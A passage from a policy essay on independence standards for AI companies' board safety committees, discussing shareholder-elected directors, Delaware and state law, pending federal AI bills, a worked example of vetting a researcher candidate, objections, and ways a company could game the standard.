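The ban on later rewards applies to the company and its allies rather than the member, partly because California voids many contracts that stop people from taking jobs. A lawyer should still check the wording. Founders and large investors would also have to sign it, because a company's policy does not bind them. Lin finds that rewards from a controlling shareholder are more likely when the power to grant them is concentrated, so it matters more that an investor who can hand out board seats on their own signs than that a fund whose committees decide does.

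Reasonable drafters will disagree about several of these rules.

| Question | Stricter choice | Looser choice | When the looser one makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| May members own shares? | None | A small holding that they can't sell until three years after leaving | A young company can't afford cash fees |
| How much career dependence is too much? | 10% | 50% | The member could easily replace the money |
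| May former employees serve? | Never | Three years after leaving | The committee lacks technical members |
| Can members serve again? | A single term | A shorter term that an outside body may renew | That body has no ties to managers |
| Can the full board override the committee? | Never | After 90 days, with published reasons | A delay would itself endanger people |
| Does the company publish votes? | Each member's vote, after a year | Totals only | Members face threats |

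The board's power to override its safety experts matters most. A delay gives employees, regulators and the press time to react, and many boards would hesitate to explain publicly why they had ignored those experts. But a board that is falling behind competitors might publish its reasons and go ahead. A company that believes its product could kill millions of people should choose the full veto.

### Who should make the finding?

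The board knows the company best and can act quickly, but its members would be judging their colleagues and could choose a convenient definition of independence. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise of an independent majority on the commercial company's board. The company clearly complies if independence only means not working there, since Altman is the only director who does. But most of the directors have business interests that could affect their judgement, and a broader definition would count those.

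Directors could also answer to outside shareholders. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, consider companies such as Google, where directors need the founders' support to keep their seats. They propose making a few directors, whom they call "enhanced-independence directors", answerable to the other shareholders instead.

Their scheme treats a director's first appointment, reappointment and removal as separate decisions. For each one, outside shareholders could have no say, a veto or the sole power to decide, which gives 27 possible combinations. If they had a veto over appointments at a company where the founder holds 60% of the votes, a candidate would need the support of the founder and a majority of the other 40%.

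Several countries have tried versions of this. Italy lets minority shareholders elect at least one director. A 2014 British rule required outside shareholders to approve independent directors at certain controlled companies. If they refused, the company could hold an ordinary vote about three months later, which the controller would normally win. In Israel, outside shareholders can veto a director's first appointment and later reappoint her against the controller's wishes. Bebchuk and Hamdani, who advised the Israeli government on these rules, favour requiring the controller and outside shareholders to agree on the first appointment, then giving the controller no say over reappointment or removal.

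They want at least two such directors on a board, but never a majority. These directors would have a decisive role only when the controller's interests conflict with other shareholders', for example when a founder sells the company a building. The founder would still set the company's strategy.

Delaware has moved in the other direction. Under the 2025 law that created the heightened presumption, ordinary independent directors can approve most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder without a vote of the other shareholders. Deals in which the controller buys out the other shareholders need both the directors' approval and that vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, call this distinction "untenable" because the directors depend on the controller just as much in both cases. Where the law does not already require a shareholder vote, they would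 accept approval by directors whose appointment a majority of the outside shareholders had supported.

That method looks suitable for model releases because they normally need no shareholder vote, but outside shareholders also profit from a release. In the earlier example, they would accept a 17% risk of catastrophe, while the public's limit was about 1%. Directors who answered to them might stop the company from overpaying for a founder's building and still approve a dangerous model. Such directors could even be less cautious than founders who have promised to give away most of their shares.

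The structure is still useful if another body replaces the outside shareholders. The company and that body would both have to approve a committee member, so the company could block an incompetent candidate. Once she was appointed, only the outside body could remove her.

Bebchuk and Hamdani's reasoning also suggests a weakness in the single six-year term. They consider term limits unnecessary and even harmful for directors elected only by outside shareholders, because the hope of reappointment gives those directors a reason to serve the shareholders well. Likewise, a body that truly represented the public should be able to reappoint a good committee member. The single term is safer if that body may be close to the managers. A trust whose first members were chosen by the company is a harder case, but the single term seems better until the trust has opposed the company at least once.

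At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the findings. It would be judging some of its own appointees, so an outside lawyer should collect the facts and write the first draft. The problem is harder at OpenAI. Only two Foundation directors don't also sit on the company's board, and both serve on the Safety and Security Committee, so they would have to judge themselves. A panel of three retired judges, paid by the Foundation, would be better suited to make the findings there.

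A public authority answers to voters and can punish a company that lies to it, as the Pentagon can with defence contractors. But an official who chose the committee could fill it with political allies, so it would be safer to give the authority only a limited right to object. The outside body would make the finding, and a state attorney general or federal regulator would have 30 days to reject it on grounds listed in the standard, such as a hidden shareholding.

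At a company like Meta, where the founder elects the whole board and there is no trust, a vote by the outside shareholders is the best readily available option. It would at least ensure that a committee member did not owe her seat entirely to the founder.

### What the law requires so far

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing state company law to require AI start-ups to set up a board safety committee. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and other private employers. They would keep up with AI's risks, recommend safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but consider AI safety important enough to justify it.

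A board could repeal its own policy but not a legal requirement, and competitors incorporated in the same state would face the same burden. But companies can reincorporate in another state, as Fidelity National did.

The proposal doesn't define independence for committee members. When Fan and Nguyen count OpenAI's past directors, they treat those who did not work for the company as independent. By that count, Holden Karnofsky was independent in 2020, although his partner, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI until that year. He resigned in 2021, citing a possible conflict because she was helping to start Anthropic. A legislature that liked the proposal could use the adapted standard's bars to define independence for committee members.

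The adapted standard would also need to strengthen the committee's powers. Fan and Nguyen's committee recommends safety rules to the board, and its task is to study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation". A committee could do that job well and still accept a risk that falls mainly on people outside the company.

They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents start-up investors, might publish a list of willing experts on its website. This would help companies that don't know where to look. But researchers who wanted to stay on the list might be reluctant to annoy investors, so a university or scientific academy would be a better host.

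Existing AI rules mostly concern documents and tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires this of large developers, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to a similar framework. Neither defines an independent director. SB 53 covers internal governance only in general terms, while the EU code lets a company assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body.

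A company can still use SB 53 to make its own promises harder to break. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under that law if it fails to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, so a company that wrote the adapted standard into such a document might face penalties for ignoring it. OpenAI wrote its framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, but according to Not For Private Gain, it is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and largely leaves out models used only inside the company. A reader should therefore check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

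The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not define independent directors, but it does have strict independence rules for outsiders. Organisations that verify the largest developers' safety measures would have to demonstrate independence from the whole AI industry, and could lose their licences if they stopped being independent. A company and the firm that audits its compliance could not have a financial interest in each other. Independence from the whole industry would be too much to ask of every committee member, but it would be a reasonable requirement for the former judge or accident investigator.

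Sponsors have since revised that bill, and it now has two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) also supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The White House has separately told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

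None of the three bills is law yet. If one passes, the company should compare its policy with the final text.

A federal law could also affect Fan and Nguyen's proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A company might argue that a requirement to have a safety committee is such a law. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

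### A researcher whose employer needs the money

Suppose a Delaware company listed on Nasdaq wants to add a senior researcher to its safety committee. She works for a non-profit that tests AI models, but is not one of its officers. The company donates $6 million of the non-profit's $10 million annual budget. She owns no shares. Two of her former colleagues now work in the company's management, and she has written that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years.

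She passes Nasdaq's automatic tests because she is not an officer, and the NYSE's because the money is a gift. If the $6 million were for research contracts instead, she would probably fail the NYSE's tests but still pass Nasdaq's.

The board could then find that nothing else interferes with her judgement and call her independent. In a Delaware court, that finding would normally give her the heightened presumption.

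She fails the adapted standard's test for business ties because her employer, a non-profit, gets 60% of its income from the company, and the limit is 5%. Unless the non-profit found new donors, the company would have to cut its gifts from $6 million to about $210,000 a year for her to qualify for the committee. The non-profit would then lose more than half its budget, and her colleagues might lose their jobs.

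The company could instead pay the non-profit in advance to cover her six-year term and the three years after it. That would cost $54 million, which a large AI company could afford. The company could not then withdraw the money if she voted against a release. But the non-profit would receive the full sum just as she joined the committee, and she might well feel grateful.

Changing employers would be simpler for her. A university post would do if the company provided less than 5% of the university's income and less than 5% of her department's. Unpaid leave from the non-profit would not be enough, because she would expect to go back.

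Her career dependence leads to the same remedy. She earns $180,000 a year and spends $300,000 a year on research, which comes to $2.4 million over five years. She also has a one-in-ten chance of a job at the company that would pay $2 million more over that period, and that chance has an expected value of $200,000. If 60% of her salary and research money depends on the company, the company controls $1.64 million of the $2.6 million total, or 63%. A foundation run by one of the founders gives the non-profit another 15% of its budget. Counting that foundation as an ally raises her ratio to 77%.

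If she moved to a university that paid her salary, and a government grant covered her research, the ratio would fall to almost zero. The ban on later rewards would also rule out a job at the company while she served and for three years afterwards.

| Check | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange tests | She passes | None |
| Shares | Her household has none | She confirms this every year |
| Business ties | 60%, against a limit of 5% | She leaves the non-profit, with no right to return |
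| Career dependence | 63% to 77%, against a limit of 25% | The university post and government grant |
| Former colleague who runs product sales | They meet at two conferences a year | She discloses it |
| Former colleague who runs security | They have dinner every month | A substitute votes on security weaknesses and anything else he answers for |
| Beliefs | A bias, but no promised vote | She discloses it and names evidence that would change her mind |
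| Her own past work | She tested the company's last two models | Another member leads any review of those tests |
| Expertise | She can question the testers without help | She fills a technical seat |

The funding is still a problem despite her published warnings. If a well-known critic approves a model, the public is more likely to believe it is safe, so her vote is especially valuable to the company. She might also soften her position without noticing, because she knows what a cut in funding would do to her colleagues.

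If the other four committee members all share her fears, the next appointee should be a knowledgeable sceptic for balance, but the imbalance is no reason to reject her.

The published finding might read:

> The trust finds that this member will be independent of the company's managers, founders and investors once she starts her university post on 1 September 2027. This finding covers decisions on training and releasing models. She is not independent of the head of security, and her substitute will vote on any decision about his work. She has told the committee that she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% over ten years. She has made no promise about how she will vote.

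If she would rather stay at the non-profit, the committee could still ask for her advice. It should pay her itself, disclose the donations whenever it uses her work, and ask her to leave before it votes.

### Objections to stricter criteria

Some companies will say that too few experts could pass. Suppose 1,000 people in the world can judge a safety report without help, and 700 of them work for AI developers or own shares in them. If half of the other 300 depend too heavily on company money, and only one in five of the rest wants the job, 30 people are left. Six companies with two technical seats each would need 12. These invented figures suggest that the pool could be large enough for a few committees but far too small for whole boards.

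Candidates can also fix many of the problems by selling shares, changing employers or finding another source of money, and more of them will do so if the company pays good fees. The standard would still exclude some brilliant people, such as an engineer who won't give up her shares. The committee can hire some of them as advisers and so keep part of what they would have offered as directors.

The checks on beliefs could give someone an excuse for a purge. A chief executive might call every cautious director a fanatic, or a government might demand the removal of anyone who wanted to slow AI down. Asking no questions about beliefs would not prevent this, because people who want to remove a critic can use her speeches and articles. The standard makes a purge harder by disqualifying only people who have promised to vote a certain way or who refuse to consider evidence, asking everybody the same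 questions, and letting only an outside body remove a member. It can't stop that body from appointing people who all think alike, but published summaries of members' views would at least let outsiders see if it had.

Investors have a strong claim too. They paid for the computers, and many are saving for retirement. A committee whose members own no shares might delay a safe product for months because they lose no money by waiting. Delays can also harm the public if the model would have helped doctors or scientists.

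Most of the company's decisions would remain with a board that investors or founders elect in the usual way. Whenever the committee orders a halt, it should give its reasons, name the evidence that would end the halt and reconsider it after 90 days. The company should explain the committee's powers before it sells shares to the public, so that investors can pay less for them or buy something else. A company that wants to create such a committee after listing should ask its shareholders to vote on it. A founder with most of the votes could approve the change alone, but would then have to defend it publicly.

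The hardest objection is that the committee might be accountable to nobody. A member whom managers can't remove and investors can't replace could be lazy, vain or wrong for six years. Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal has an advantage here because its directors have to satisfy the outside shareholders who vote on them, but no comparable group of voters represents everyone an AI model might harm.

The adapted standard makes up for this only in part. The outside body can remove a member who neglects the work, a public authority can reject an appointment, and publishing each member's vote after a year lets outsiders criticise her record. The committee's power is also narrow, since it can stop the company from doing something dangerous but can't order it to release a model, hire a friend or spend money on a favourite project. That limits the damage a bad committee can do, though it could still set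 the company back by a year.

### How a company could game the standard

A determined company could follow every clause and still get the votes it wants. The easiest way is to choose agreeable people, because no list of ties can identify someone who just dislikes arguments. A committee that approves 40 decisions in a row without asking for another test may do so because managers are careful or because its members are timid. An assessor could find out which by asking the committee's researchers what problems they reported and what the members did about them. The committee could also ask an outside tester to put a serious flaw in a practice report once a year and see whether anyone notices.

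Money can reach a member indirectly. The company might stop donating to her employer and a founder's foundation might start, or a supplier might offer her husband a consulting contract. Warning signs include a new donor who appears just before her appointment, a payment that comes to 4.9% of her employer's income, and a former employer that keeps her office empty. The questionnaire should ask about her present ties and any changes in the 12 months before she joined.

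Managers can also choose when to hold a vote. If a member has to step aside whenever the head of security's work is under review, managers could add a minor security question to a release decision so that the member's substitute votes instead. The committee's lawyer should separate the security question from the release decision, and the annual report should compare how substitutes and regular members voted. The report should also give the typical time between the delivery of documents and the vote, since a gap of six hours would suggest that members weren't reading much of them.

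Counting independent directors without naming them makes errors hard to catch. According to Fan and Nguyen, OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 reported eight voting directors, six of them independent. They could find only seven directors at the time of the filing, and only four who did not work for the company. The filing for 2020 reported four independent directors, while they counted five. Errors in both directions look more like carelessness than deceit. A finding that named each director and gave reasons would have let any reader spot the mistakes.

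An assessor can detect some tricks by comparing the models and major updates the company announced during the year with the decisions that reached the committee. If the company released 12 models and the committee reviewed seven, someone decided that the other five could not cause a catastrophe. The assessor should ask who decided this and whether that person's bonus depended on the release date.
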